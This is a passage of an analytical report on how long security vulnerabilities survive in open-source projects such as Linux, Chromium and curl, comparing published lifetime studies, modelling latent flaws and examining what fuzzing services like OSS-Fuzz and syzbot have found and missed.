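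Alexopoulos and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in lifetime between types of flaw when they looked at Linux, Chromium and Firefox separately. Type had appeared to matter when they combined all 11 projects, where failures to check input properly lasted 1,354 days on average and general coding mistakes, such as endless loops, lasted 1,761 days. But in Firefox, general coding mistakes had the shortest average lifetime, at 715 days.

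This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within the groups that make it up. For example, flaws of every type might last five years in Linux and two years in Chromium. If most of the Linux flaws are timing errors and most of the Chromium flaws are overflows, timing errors will seem to last longer than overflows in the combined data, even though the difference is between the projects.

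The same problem may affect Li and Paxson's result. They report that balancing the data across projects didn't change it, but SQL injection mostly occurs in web applications and buffer overflows in C programs, so the type of flaw is hard to separate from the type of software.

Alexopoulos and colleagues go further and suggest that all vulnerabilities in a project are equally hard to find, meaning that people discover them in random order. Their evidence is too weak for that. A test that finds no significant difference doesn't prove that there is none, and the result for Firefox (p = 0.075) was close to the usual threshold of 0.05. They also sorted flaws into only six broad categories, based on the coding mistake rather than on why people missed it, which can't separate an error inside one function from a mismatch between two functions.

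The evidence on severity is more consistent, and it suggests that worse flaws are not found sooner. Li and Paxson found almost no correlation between severity scores and lifetimes (−0.06). Przymus and colleagues found much the same in the Linux kernel, where the median lifetime was 2,115 days for flaws rated Critical and 1,562 days for those rated Low. This makes sense if searchers can't tell how serious a flaw is until they have found it.

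### Why other studies get different numbers

Li and Paxson estimated much shorter lifetimes than Alexopoulos and colleagues did. They studied 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 projects, calculated a median lifetime for each project, and found that half of these medians were above 438 days. To get a lower bound, they ran the blame command on the lines that each fix changed or removed and used the most recent date. This gave a lifetime of less than ten days for 6.5% of the flaws. When they checked those cases, they found that someone had recently edited the same code for another reason. Even by this lower bound, a third of the flaws had lasted more than three years, and one in Kerberos, a network login system, had lasted more than 21.

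When Alexopoulos and colleagues tested Li and Paxson's method on flaws with known origins, its estimates were 347 days too low on average, against a true average of 1,248 days. This doesn't support the claim by Alexopoulos and colleagues that the two studies' results differ "by an order of magnitude". Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of projects and the averaging method. Most of Li and Paxson's projects contributed only one flaw, and a median of project medians gives a small web application as much weight as the Linux kernel.

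Early estimates of how long flaws lasted in the Linux kernel were higher. In 2010 the journalist Jonathan Corbet looked at 80 kernel vulnerabilities and found that they had lasted roughly five years on average. Cook (2016), a kernel security developer, looked at 557 and also got about five years. Two days later, Cook added a newly disclosed flaw, CVE-2016-5195, which raised the average for Critical flaws from 3.3 to 5.2 years because there had been only two others.

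Cook took the dates from Ubuntu's security team, which also supplied the 885 Linux flaws that Alexopoulos and colleagues used in their test. But those flaws had lasted only 3.6 years on average. The two sets cover different years, but the gap is probably due more to Cook including flaws older than the git history, which the test left out. Even counted only from 2005, when that history begins, these older flaws are among the longest-lived in Cook's set.

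A flaw's age can also be counted from release to release, since most users aren't exposed to it until a version containing it comes out. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) did this for 201 flaws in three encryption libraries and found a median of 4.18 years. Its figure for OpenSSL alone was 4.14 years, while Alexopoulos and colleagues got 6.9. Part of the gap may be the time code spent waiting for release, because OpenSSL brought out a major version only every two to three years. It isn't clear which figure is more accurate, because Blessing and colleagues relied on the project's lists of affected versions, which may leave out old ones, and nobody had tested the weighted-average method behind the 6.9 figure on OpenSSL.

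The paper's other averages also need some caution. It reports averages of 6.16, 2.35 and 9.43 years for the three libraries, and 5.13 years overall. These figures are inconsistent, because only 22 of the 201 flaws came from the library with the 2.35-year average, too few to bring the overall average down to 5.13.

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, reported in 2020 that a vulnerability typically goes undetected for 218 weeks, or 4.2 years. Its data came from packages for languages such as JavaScript and Python rather than from large C projects.

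The 4.1 years for the 11 projects is an average, while the 4.18 years for the encryption libraries is a median, so the two figures can't be compared directly. In an exponential distribution the average is 1.44 times the median, so a median of 4.18 years would correspond to an average of about six years. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) uses "lifetime" for a different period, the time during which a flaw is public but the project may not have fixed it.

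### The Linux kernel in 2026

The most recent measurements come from the Linux kernel, whose CVE records now usually name the commit that introduced the flaw. *Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026) uses these records to calculate the age of vulnerabilities fixed between 2021 and November 2026. From 2022 to 2025, the median age at the fix stayed between 3.1 and 3.4 years, a little below the 3.7 years that Alexopoulos and colleagues had found for Linux. In 2026, as AI-assisted search spread, the median rose to 4.9 years, and the share of flaws more than ten years old rose from about 16% to 25%. The paper is a draft, and AI models collected and analyzed the data.

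The age of the flaws people find depends on their methods as well as on the code. If a new method is good at finding old flaws, the typical age at discovery rises, even though the code is no worse. The older average of four years therefore describes the flaws people found with the tools they had at the time.

Beale also found that the median fix changed seven lines, both for flaws less than a year old and for those more than four years old. The number of lines is only a rough measure of difficulty, but there is no sign here that flaws survive because they are complicated to repair.

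Przymus and colleagues found a median lifetime of 1,976 days, or 5.4 years, for kernel vulnerabilities with CVE records published since February 2024. They studied six long-term versions of the kernel, which receive fixes for years but few new features. They counted a flaw separately in each version it affected and measured its lifetime until the fix reached that version. This method gives old flaws extra weight, because a flaw from 2010 can appear in all six versions, while one from 2024 may appear only in the newest.

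The median ranged from 1,112 days in the newest of these versions to 2,677 days in the oldest. Przymus and colleagues conclude that newer versions get fixes sooner. They may be right, but part of the difference arises because older versions contain older code. The oldest version came out in 2019 and has gained little new code since, so most of the flaws that developers fixed in it in 2025 had to be more than five years old.

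*The Scrutiny Gradient* (Bommarito, 2026) looks beyond the kernel at 22 projects that make up a basic Linux system, including Bash, sudo and OpenSSL. This unfinished draft reports that vulnerabilities with CVE records had a median age of 4.7 years when they were found.

| Study | Flaws covered | Start of the count | End of the count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | 557 in the Linux kernel | Release with the flaw | Release with the fix | Average about 5 years |
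| Li and Paxson | 3,094 in 682 projects | Latest change to the repaired lines | Fixing commit | Median project 1.2 years |
| Blessing and colleagues | 201 in 3 encryption libraries | First affected release | Release with the fix | Median 4.2 years |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | 5,436 in 11 projects | Known date or weighted average | Last fixing commit | Average 4.1 years, median 3.0 |
| Przymus and colleagues | 6,464 in the Linux kernel | Introducing commit | Fix in each long-term version | Median 5.4 years |
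| Beale | About 18,700 fixes in the Linux kernel | Introducing commit | Fixing commit | Median 3.1–3.4 years in 2022–25, 4.9 in 2026 |

Ordinary bugs don't last nearly as long as security flaws. Qu's *kernel bugs* (2026), an analysis on an investment firm's blog, dated 125,183 kernel bugs of every kind and found that they lasted 2.1 years on average. The median was 0.7 years, according to Slashdot's *How Long Does It Take to Fix Linux Kernel Bugs?*. One likely reason is that users notice ordinary bugs but rarely trigger vulnerabilities.

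But the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Alexopoulos and colleagues note that bugs fixed before the next release often get no CVE record, so studies based on these records miss many flaws that lasted only days or weeks. The studies also miss flaws that nobody has found yet, some of which may already be older than any in the table.

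## What can the ages of known flaws say about unknown ones?

Researchers can estimate how many flaws remain in the code from the ages of those already fixed. The estimate depends on a few assumptions that rarely hold, so it can be far too low or far too high.

### From ages to a number

Suppose developers add 100 vulnerabilities a year to a project, and each lasts 4.1 years on average, as in the 11 projects that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied. If this has gone on for a long time and people fix flaws as fast as developers add them, the project is in a steady state. It then contains about 410 latent flaws at any time:

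latent flaws = flaws added per year × average lifetime in years

This is Little's law, best known from the study of queues. If 100 customers an hour enter a shop and each stays for six minutes, there are ten in the shop on average. The rule holds however much the individual times vary. If a project gained 100 new flaws a year, Chromium's average lifetime of 758 days would mean about 210 latent flaws, and tcpdump's 3,169 days would mean about 870.

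Nobody can count the flaws that developers add in a year, so anyone who uses the formula has to substitute the number fixed in a year. The two numbers are equal only in a steady state.

The exponential distribution implies that a flaw's chance of discovery in the coming year is the same however long it has already lasted. For an average lifetime of 4.1 years, that chance is 1 − e^(−1/4.1), or about 22%. Of 100 new flaws, 78 would remain undiscovered after one year, 61 after two and about 9 after ten. Those nine would last another 4.1 years on average.

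Google (2024) calls this a half-life and uses it to simulate a codebase whose developers gradually switch to memory-safe languages, which prevent errors such as buffer overflows. In the simulation, memory errors fell even though the amount of unsafe code was still growing, because the older unsafe code kept losing its flaws. But the half-life comes from flaws that people eventually found, and the others may not decay at the same rate, or at all.

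### Flaws that never enter the data

Researchers can measure a flaw's lifetime only if someone finds it. If developers also added 20 flaws a year that no current method can detect, the project would have 400 of them after 20 years, bringing its latent flaws to about 810 instead of 410. Researchers would still see 100 fixes a year and an average lifetime of 4.1 years.

Readers of the Linux news site LWN argued about this in 2010, after Corbet's article on the ages of 80 kernel vulnerabilities. Corbet had found some comfort in how many of that year's known vulnerabilities came from older code. A reader, martinfick (2010), in *Kernel vulnerabilities*, replied that people might simply be bad at finding the new ones, and that known bugs are not conclusive evidence of the total. Another reader, nix, imagined a very common kind of flaw that almost always takes at least ten years to find. If such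 a flaw existed, the data would look the same even if developers were adding more flaws every year. nix thought this unlikely, but Corbet's data did not rule it out.

A model by Lohn (2018), in *Timelines for In-Code Discovery of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Supply-Chain Attacks*, shows why even a very good exponential fit doesn't help. Lohn measured how much of the code in several projects changed from one version to the next, on the assumption that developers notice a well-hidden flaw only when they edit the line that contains it. The share of lines changed after n versions was roughly

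P = A(1 − e^(−λn))

where A is the share that developers will ever change and λ is how quickly they get to it. For Firefox, A was 78% for code in C++ and only 32% for code in JavaScript.

According to the C++ curve, about 40% of lines are unchanged after 40 versions, and more than half of those will never change. An old unnoticed flaw is therefore more likely than a new one to be in a neglected part of the code. Lohn concludes that the longer a flaw has been there, "the more likely it is to remain", which contradicts the constant 22% chance.

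However, the flaws that developers find in this model have exponentially distributed lifetimes, whatever the value of A. A project where people will eventually find every flaw could have the same lifetime curve and average as one where they will find only a third. The mathematical point holds even though editing is a crude stand-in for discovery, since an auditor can read a line without changing it and a developer can change a line without noticing the flaw.

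Counts of flaws per line of code have the same weakness. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, found up to 0.033 reported vulnerabilities per thousand lines in the code added or changed in each version of the operating system OpenBSD. They pointed out that these densities would increase as people reported more vulnerabilities.

### Easy flaws, hard flaws and changing effort

Even if people eventually find every flaw, some take much longer to find than others. In Qu's data on kernel bugs of all kinds, bugs in drivers for the CAN bus, a network used in vehicles, lasted 4.2 years on average, while those in BPF, a heavily fuzzed part of the kernel, lasted 1.1 years. Pebblebed's *Who Writes the Bugs?* reports that bugs fixed by their own author lasted 0.88 years, and bugs fixed by someone else 2.59 years. Authors may spot their own mistakes sooner, but they also move on to other work,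 which leaves the oldest bugs for other people to fix.

Even if developers add few hard flaws, these can make up much of the total number of latent flaws while barely affecting the average age of the flaws people fix. Imagine a 20-year-old project where developers add 100 ordinary flaws a year, which last 4.1 years on average, and 20 hard ones, which last 50. In the project's twentieth year, people would fix about 106 flaws with an average age of 4.3 years, and the steady-state formula would give an estimate of about 450 latent flaws. The actual number would be about 740. Hard flaws would account for 330 of these, but only 7 of the 106 fixed that year.

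The formula also assumes that people search equally hard every year. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) found that factors outside the software affected the rate of discovery much more than the software's quality did, at least early in a product's life. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found that at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, the number of people fixing vulnerabilities rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. A drop in fixes could therefore mean that fewer flaws remained or that fewer people were working on them.

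Search effort has changed especially fast since AI tools became useful. Willison (2026) quotes the developer Willy Tarreau, who says that the Linux kernel's security list used to receive two or three reports a week, but by early 2026 was receiving five to ten a day, most of them correct. A 22% yearly chance of discovery, calculated from flaws fixed up to 2020, is unlikely to still apply to the kernel.

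Finally, no flaw can be older than the code that contains it. *A twenty-five years old curl bug* (Stenberg, 2024) reports a flaw in curl, a widely used data transfer tool, that lasted 9,039 days, almost 25 years. A project that began in 2015 can't have a flaw that old yet, however poorly people check it for flaws.

This limit makes a young project's flaws look short-lived. If developers add flaws at a constant rate and each flaw has a 22% chance of being found every year, the flaws fixed in the project's fifth year are 2.0 years old on average. The average rises to 3.1 years in the tenth year and 3.9 in the twentieth. It nearly doubles even though the rate of new flaws and the chance of finding each one stay the same.

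Grouping flaws by the year they were introduced causes the opposite problem. As Qu points out, a kernel bug introduced in 2022 can't have lasted ten years by 2026, so recent bugs look short-lived. Qu tried to avoid this by comparing only the share of bugs found within a year, which rose from 0% for bugs introduced in 2010 to 69% for those from 2022. But the 0% is probably an artifact, because Qu's data relies on a label that kernel developers add to fixes and began using widely only around 2013. Bugs from 2010 that someone fixed within a year would mostly be missing.

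### Why are fixed flaws getting older?

Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the average age of vulnerabilities when fixed rose by about 43 days a year. The rise was clear in Chromium, Linux and the Apache HTTP Server, and less certain in four other projects. Firefox, Wireshark, tcpdump and FFmpeg had no particular trend. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025), a study of software packages, also found that average lifespans rose in most of the collections it examined, even though more people were taking part.

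The optimistic explanation is that people are clearing an old stock of flaws while developers add fewer new ones. In the article excerpted in Linux Today's *Kernel vulnerabilities*, Corbet recalled hearing this from a prominent kernel developer, who said that new static analysis tools were turning up ancient holes. Corbet took this to mean that "we are fixing security problems faster than we are creating them". In a 2026 comment quoted by rgmoore (2026), in *Significant raise of reports*, Tarreau similarly suspected that people were reporting bugs faster than developers wrote them and hoped that the kernel was "purging a long backlog".

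The pessimistic explanation is that developers add flaws at least as fast as others remove them, and that flaws are getting older simply because the code is.

The size of the increase doesn't settle the question. If developers stopped adding flaws and the chance of discovery stayed constant, the average age of flaws when fixed would rise by a year every year, since every remaining flaw would be a year older. An increase of 43 days is much smaller, but a modest fall in the number of new flaws could still explain it. So could the aging of young projects, which in the example above adds about 80 days a year between the fifth and tenth years and about 30 days a year over the following decade.

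For Linux, the researchers also had a set of flaws with known origins, whose ages rose by 155 days a year between 2011 and 2020. Because this set starts with the kernel's git history in 2005, a flaw fixed in 2011 could be at most six years old, and one fixed in 2020 at most fifteen. Some of the increase therefore comes from how the researchers built the set.

Alexopoulos and colleagues used the shape of the distribution to try to choose between the explanations. They argued that if developers were adding fewer flaws, young flaws should become scarcer among the fixes and the shape should gradually change. Instead, the distribution stayed exponential while its average rose, so they considered the pessimistic explanation more likely.

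This test would detect a sudden drop in new flaws but could easily miss a slow one. If the number of new flaws had been falling by 5% a year for a long time, the ages of fixed flaws would still follow an exponential curve, with an average of 5.2 years instead of 4.1. The researchers also illustrated their point with exponential curves fitted to the data from different periods, but such curves would look exponential whatever the data.

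Their comparison with the age of the code is more informative. For each year, they took the project as it stood on July 1 and calculated how long ago someone had last changed each line. Both the code and the fixed vulnerabilities got older over time in Chromium, Linux and the Apache HTTP Server, and slightly younger in Firefox. We would expect this if flaws are getting older mainly because the code is, although four projects are not many. It doesn't show that developers are adding more flaws than before.

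In all four projects, the fixed vulnerabilities were younger on average than the code as a whole. This could mean that people had already removed many of the flaws in the older code, or that they searched the newer code more.

In some projects, most clearly Chromium, the gap between the two ages also widened. Alexopoulos and colleagues suggest that parts of the code may be maturing, meaning they have few vulnerabilities left to find. If so, the age of newly fixed flaws should eventually level off, even as the code keeps getting older. Shi, Zou and colleagues offer some support for this in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, where they concluded that both projects became less vulnerable over time, though today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code.

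Old code may seem mature only because nobody is searching it. Alexopoulos and colleagues considered this objection but doubted that people search old code very differently from even older code. In 2026, the number of CVE records per kernel release rose from about 500 to nearly 2,000, often because of flaws in old or obscure drivers, according to Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026). This makes the objection look stronger, because at least some old kernel code that had seemed mature still had plenty of flaws. That may not be true of Chromium, where the evidence for maturing was better.

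### What should happen when search suddenly improves?

If the stock of latent flaws is finite, a much better search method should turn up a surge of old flaws at first, then fewer and younger ones. For example, suppose a new method finds every flaw five times as fast in the project with 410 latent flaws. This cuts the average lifetime from 4.1 years to 0.82, while developers still add 100 flaws a year.

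| Year | Flaws found | Average age when found (years) | Latent flaws at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new method | 100 | 4.1 | 410 |
| 1 | 331 | 4.0 | 179 |
| 2 | 168 | 3.1 | 111 |
| 3 | 120 | 1.9 | 90 |
| 4 | 106 | 1.2 | 84 |
| Long run | 100 | 0.8 | 82 |

During the surge, the steady-state formula greatly overestimates the number of latent flaws. Multiplying the first year's 331 finds by their average age gives about 1,300, but the project never had more than 410. Most of those finds were flaws that had accumulated before the surge, so they are a poor measure of how many flaws developers add. Applying the formula to the kernel's 2026 figures would be the same mistake.

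The average age in the table doesn't rise, because the new method speeds up the discovery of all flaws equally. It would rise if the method were also good at finding flaws that earlier methods had missed. In the project with both ordinary and hard flaws, the 740 latent flaws are 6.4 years old on average. A method that found ordinary and hard flaws equally well would at first raise the average age of newly found flaws from 4.3 years to 6.4.

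Something like this seems to have happened in the Linux kernel, where Beale found that the median age of fixed vulnerabilities jumped in 2026. This suggests that AI-assisted search is finding flaws that earlier searches tended to miss, as well as finding the usual ones faster. The jump doesn't show whether those flaws were hard to recognize or just in code that few people had searched.

The first bugs found by a new technique may also be the best available sample of those still undiscovered. In the 2010 debate on LWN, a reader called bfields suggested looking only at bugs discovered by one new technique, if few of them would have been found without it. Their ages might then resemble those of a random sample. This would be fairer than using all known flaws, but would still leave out anything the new technique can't find.

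In the long run, the number of finds in the table returns to 100 a year, not to zero, because developers keep adding flaws. One commenter on *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) quoted Mozilla's statement that "The defects are finite". Another replied that developers will keep introducing bugs as long as they write software, and a third that AI checks could catch those bugs before release. If such checks work, the yearly number could fall well below 100. But a project whose developers write more code could have just as many finds as before, even after its old flaws have been fixed, so the age of new finds is a better sign of depletion than their number.

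Stenberg (2026), who leads curl, argued in *Approaching zero bugs?* that if tools can find nearly every bug, they should soon be finding only recent vulnerabilities, and the rate of bug fixes should fall rapidly. As of April 2026, neither curl's fix rate nor the average age of its vulnerabilities had started to fall.

The age test may be slow to show a change, because Stenberg expected the change to appear in the average age of all of curl's known vulnerabilities. *More views on curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2025) gives an average of about eight years, and 188 vulnerabilities were known by then. If the next 20 found had only just been introduced, the average would still be about 7.2 years. The average age of the vulnerabilities found each year would show a change much sooner.

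Even without that delay, the lack of a decline wouldn't prove that the stock of flaws is endless. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected modern fuzzing to cause a surge and then a decline in the ages of memory-related flaws in Linux, but saw neither in the data up to 2020. One of their explanations was that people kept inventing new fuzzing techniques, each of which could find more old flaws. AI models are also improving, so a series of overlapping surges could look like one long surge. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that flaws were still being found in curl in November 2026, when a single automated scan led to five more confirmed vulnerabilities.

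## What has fuzzing found, and what has it missed?

Fuzzers have found tens of thousands of bugs in open-source code since 2016, many of them in projects that people had already reviewed and tested for years. But a fuzzer tests only the code it can reach and reports only errors that make a program visibly fail. Old vulnerabilities therefore keep turning up in projects with a long history of fuzzing.

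### How a modern fuzzer works

The simplest fuzzers send a program random data, which most programs reject at once. If the photo viewer expects every file to start with the same four bytes, random data has about one chance in four billion of passing that check. Modern fuzzers usually start from valid samples instead, and they measure coverage, meaning which parts of the code each input causes the program to run. Ding and Le Goues, in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, describe the method as a loop:

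1. Pick an input from a pool, which at first holds only the samples.
2. Change it slightly, for example by flipping one bit.
3. Run the program on the changed input and record which code ran.
4. If the program failed, report the bug and save the input.
5. If it didn't fail but reached code that no earlier input had reached, add the changed input to the pool.
6. Repeat until time runs out.

Step 5 lets the fuzzer gradually get to code that random data would almost never reach. For example, if a small change to a photo makes the viewer run its caption code for the first time, the fuzzer keeps that photo and goes on changing it.

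The fuzzer produces only a string of bytes. A harness turns those bytes into whatever the code under test expects and calls that code, so the choice of harness determines which parts of a project the fuzzer can reach. Sanitizers determine which errors count as failures. AddressSanitizer, which would have exposed Heartbleed, detects invalid memory access. Other sanitizers detect the use of memory the program hasn't filled yet, or two threads changing the same data at the same time.

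An operating system kernel needs a different kind of input. Syzkaller, Google's fuzzer for the Linux kernel, uses handwritten descriptions to generate sequences of system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. A service called syzbot runs syzkaller continuously on current kernel versions and emails bug reports to developers.

### How much have OSS-Fuzz and syzbot found?

Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free fuzzing service for important open-source projects, in December 2016. Developers write the harnesses, and Google supplies the computers and keeps testing new versions of the code. After five months, the service was running 10 trillion test inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs, including 264 potential vulnerabilities, in 47 projects (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017, *OSS-Fuzz*). By May 2025, it had found over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects,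 according to the latest total on the project's own page (Google, *OSS-Fuzz*).

Syzbot had reported more than 13,500 bugs to kernel mailing lists since 2017, according to *Syzbot BoF* (Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues, 2025). *Syzbot 7 years of continuous kernel fuzzing*, a set of slides from the 2023 Linux Plumbers Conference, put the number at about 6,000. The two totals probably count different things. Bursey, Amiri Sani and Qian calculated in *SyzRetrospector* that syzbot had found about 2.6 bugs a day over its lifetime, and at that rate it would have found only about 1,900 more in the two years between the totals.

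Most of the bugs OSS-Fuzz has found are not serious vulnerabilities. Ding and Le Goues sorted 23,907 of them by type and found that 52% mainly made a program crash, hang or run out of memory. Another 14% could expose private data in memory, as Heartbleed did. Only 2% were writes past the end of a block of memory, the type most likely to let an attacker take control. All these figures predate the AI-driven search for bugs in 2026.

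### What happens after a project joins

OSS-Fuzz tends to find bugs most often in a project's first days. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1.12 million fuzzing sessions in 878 projects. The first session found a bug in 36% of the projects and the second in 20%. The share was below 5% by the 26th session and then stayed near a median of 2.2%, even after more than 2,000 sessions.

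Nearly all the projects ran one session a day, so the remaining 2.2% would amount to about eight sessions a year that still found something in an average project, several years after it joined.

It is less clear whether these later finds are old bugs or new ones. Keller, Meyers and Meneely (2023), in *What Happens When We Fuzz?*, found that the number of bugs reported fell over time in 94.6% of 562 projects. Of the bugs they could date, 47% were older than the project's enrollment. When they removed those, only 51.9% of projects still showed a decline, about what would be expected by chance if there were no trend. This suggests that reports fall mainly because fuzzing uses up the old bugs, while developers keep adding new ones at about the same rate.

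However, excluding bugs older than a project's enrollment biases the result. The count of newer bugs starts at zero on the day the project enrolls and can only rise at first. Some projects without a decline may therefore have been adding fewer bugs than before.

Ding and Le Goues saw that new finds also come in bursts, with long quiet periods between them. The bursts may follow changes in the code or in how much of it the fuzzer reaches. Shirai and colleagues found that coverage had changed in about four fifths of the sessions that found a bug, but in only two fifths of those that didn't. Coverage rose when the fuzzer reached more code and probably fell when developers added code that the fuzzer hadn't reached yet.

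Fuzzing can find many new bugs even in a project that has been fuzzed before. Gaynor's *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* describes adding two related image-processing programs to OSS-Fuzz in 2017 and 2018. Both had already been heavily fuzzed and audited. Hanno Böck had written that, after a review by Google, ImageMagick had no bugs left that were trivial to find by fuzzing. OSS-Fuzz began finding security issues in each program within hours, and eventually found more than 425 across the two.

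### How long had the bugs been there?

Keller and colleagues started with 44,102 OSS-Fuzz issues and dated both the origin and the fix of 8,048. The median lifespan of these bugs was 324 days, and 59% lasted a year or less. Developers typically fixed a bug within two days of the fuzzer's report, so almost all of that time passed before anyone knew about the bug.

This figure is much lower than the median of nearly three years that Alexopoulos and colleagues found for vulnerabilities in 11 large projects. Keller and colleagues compared it with Li and Paxson's figure of 438 days and concluded that OSS-Fuzz has helped shorten lifespans.

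The comparison is weak evidence for that. The two studies cover different projects, and OSS-Fuzz had labeled only 21% of its bugs as security-related. In Qu's data, kernel bugs of all types, found by any method, had an even shorter median lifespan of 0.7 years. The 324-day figure also depends on when each project joined OSS-Fuzz. If a project joined ten years after a bug was introduced, even a perfect fuzzer would record a lifespan of ten years.

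### Did fuzzing shorten the lives of Linux flaws?

A better test is to compare flaws in the same project before and after fuzzing became common. Alexopoulos and colleagues tried this with Linux CVE records, comparing memory errors, the natural target of fuzzers, with all other flaws. Developers began using modern fuzzers widely around 2016, but the ages of memory flaws didn't show the expected surge and later fall. The average ages of the two groups followed the same trend through 2020.

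In the kernel's USB drivers, each new fuzzing technique reached old errors that the previous one had missed, so the expected drop in age may just have been delayed. Of the five longest-lived flaws with known origins in the researchers' set, four were kernel memory errors about 13 years old or more. Syzkaller found two of those four in USB drivers in 2019. Andrey Konovalov had already reported a batch of USB flaws from fuzzing in 2017, and he found another batch in 2019 after resuming the work. Peng and Payer then built a fuzzer that imitates USB devices and found more flaws in kernel versions that people had already fuzzed extensively.

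Another reason may be that the data left out most of fuzzing's successes. By the time of the study, developers had fixed more than 3,000 bugs that syzkaller had found. Most never got a CVE record, sometimes because developers fixed them before the next release and sometimes because nobody had worked out whether they affected security. A fuzzer shortens lifetimes mostly by catching bugs soon after they appear, and those bugs are the most likely to be missing from the data. The test therefore shows that very old memory flaws still turned up despite fuzzing, but it doesn't show that fuzzing failed to catch new ones quickly.

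The kernel project now assigns CVE numbers to far more fixes, so a repeat of the test would miss fewer of these bugs. Anyone repeating it would also have to separate the effects of fuzzing from those of AI tools.

### Bugs that a fuzzer cannot yet find

Fuzzers often find bugs that they couldn't have found earlier. Bursey and colleagues took 695 kernel bugs that syzbot had found and recreated older versions of the kernel and the fuzzer to see when syzbot could first have found each one. 68% of the bugs had been out of its reach for some time, and 40% for more than 258 days. A quarter took more than 738 days to find.

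| What made the bug findable | Share of bugs |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because syzbot could have found it from the start | 31.5% |
| A change elsewhere in the kernel | 23.3% |
| New or updated descriptions of system calls | 20.6% |
| The repair of another bug that was in the way | 13.8% |
| A change in how syzkaller works | 10.5% |
| A new or improved sanitizer | 0.3% |

The last row understates the importance of sanitizers. They helped find 42% of the bugs, but most of the work on them was finished early, so few discoveries were delayed until a new one was built. The real delays are probably longer, because the study left out bugs that the researchers couldn't reproduce, including many errors that depend on exact timing, and didn't count any time before syzbot started in 2017.

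Some bugs keep a fuzzer from finding others, but developers don't consider all of these blocking bugs worth fixing. In a July 2026 discussion among kernel developers, Theodore Tso wrote that the syzbot bugs he had seen required full control of the machine or a deliberately damaged file system, and suggested being more selective. Tetsuo Handa replied that one minor bug can keep syzbot from finding critical bugs in other parts of the kernel. Both can be right, since a bug that is harmless in itself may still stop the fuzzer from testing whatever comes after it.

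### Code that no harness reaches

In December 2024, a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, which plays audio and video on many Linux desktops and had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* explains that GStreamer had only two active fuzzers, which together covered about 19% of its code. OpenSSL had 139 fuzzers. The article adds that developers who are not security experts may enroll a project and then assume it is safe. Some enrolled projects fail to build, so OSS-Fuzz isn't testing them.

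A project can have good coverage and still depend on code that nobody fuzzes. Poppler, a library for displaying PDF files, had 16 fuzzers and coverage of about 60%. Evince, a document viewer that uses Poppler, also came with a library for DjVu, a format that was popular for scanned documents around 2000. OSS-Fuzz's build for Poppler didn't include the DjVu library, which was on millions of computers, and the GitHub researcher found a critical vulnerability in it.

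Harness authors also tend to choose code that reads files, because hostile data usually enters there. Researchers were still reporting vulnerabilities in Exiv2, a library for photo metadata, after more than three years of continuous fuzzing. GitHub attributes this to the code that writes metadata, which had received less attention.

In the kernel, missing descriptions of system calls have the same effect as missing harnesses. A developer introduced a memory leak in the nilfs file system in 2014, but syzkaller had no descriptions for it until September 2020. Syzbot found the leak 57 days later. Existing descriptions also go out of date as the kernel changes. Of the bugs that became findable through work on descriptions, 42% needed an update to an old description rather than a new one.

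### Errors that cause no crash

One of the bugs Bursey and colleagues examined was a mismatch between a USB driver and its device over which way data should flow. From 2015 on, the request failed without a warning, so syzbot had nothing to report. In May 2021 a developer added a check that printed a warning, and syzbot found the bug two days later.

Many vulnerabilities don't cause even a failed request. If a program doesn't check whether a user may open a file, it opens the file and carries on normally. Keller and colleagues compared what the fuzzer found with the types of vulnerability in the same projects' CVE records. The records included types the fuzzer hadn't found, such as missing permission checks, weak encryption and commands slipped into data.

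They also report that only 9.2% of the fuzzer's bugs matched the type of a known vulnerability in the same project, and take this as a sign that fuzzing is far from comprehensive. The list of missing types is better evidence for that conclusion, because the 9.2% is a share of the fuzzer's bugs and doesn't show what share of vulnerabilities a fuzzer could find.

Developers can program a fuzzer to detect other kinds of failure. On December 16, 2021, six days after Apache released the fix for Log4Shell, Google announced changes to help OSS-Fuzz detect the bug. But someone first has to realize that a behavior is dangerous, which took eight years with Log4Shell.

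### Inputs that are hard to produce

Some file formats include a checksum, a number computed from the rest of the file to reveal damage. When a fuzzer changes one byte, the checksum no longer matches, and the program may reject the file before running the code that testers want to reach. Testers often remove the check from the copy of the program they fuzz. Video files are harder to fuzz because they contain many nested parts that have to agree with one another. GitHub's *Uncovering GStreamer secrets* describes a program the researcher wrote to generate MP4 video files from scratch for testing GStreamer.

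Other bugs appear only when events happen in a particular order. Most fuzzers record each step from one block of code to the next, but not the longer path that led there. Suppose a program has two plugins that change the same data, and it fails only if the second runs before the first. A fuzzer that has already covered all the individual steps records nothing new when an input reverses the order, so it may discard that input instead of building on it. Reaching a rare state can also take a lot of computing. Participants in the July 2026 kernel discussion estimated that one networking bug had taken about 420 machine-days of fuzzing to find.

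A fuzzer can run the faulty line many times without triggering the error. GitHub gives the example of a small web server that divides by zero if one number in a request is exactly 4,312. A fuzzer ran that function 1,910 times without finding the error, and coverage couldn't guide it there because every line had already run.

Fuzzers also miss bugs that take very large inputs or long runs to trigger. One flaw in libxml2, a library for reading structured text, requires an input larger than two gigabytes, while AFL limits inputs to about one megabyte. A flaw in Poppler took 12 hours to trigger, but fuzzers usually stop each run after a fraction of a second. These requirements can also make such flaws hard to exploit, and GitHub considered an attack using the Poppler flaw unrealistic.

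### A twenty-year-old flaw in OpenSSL

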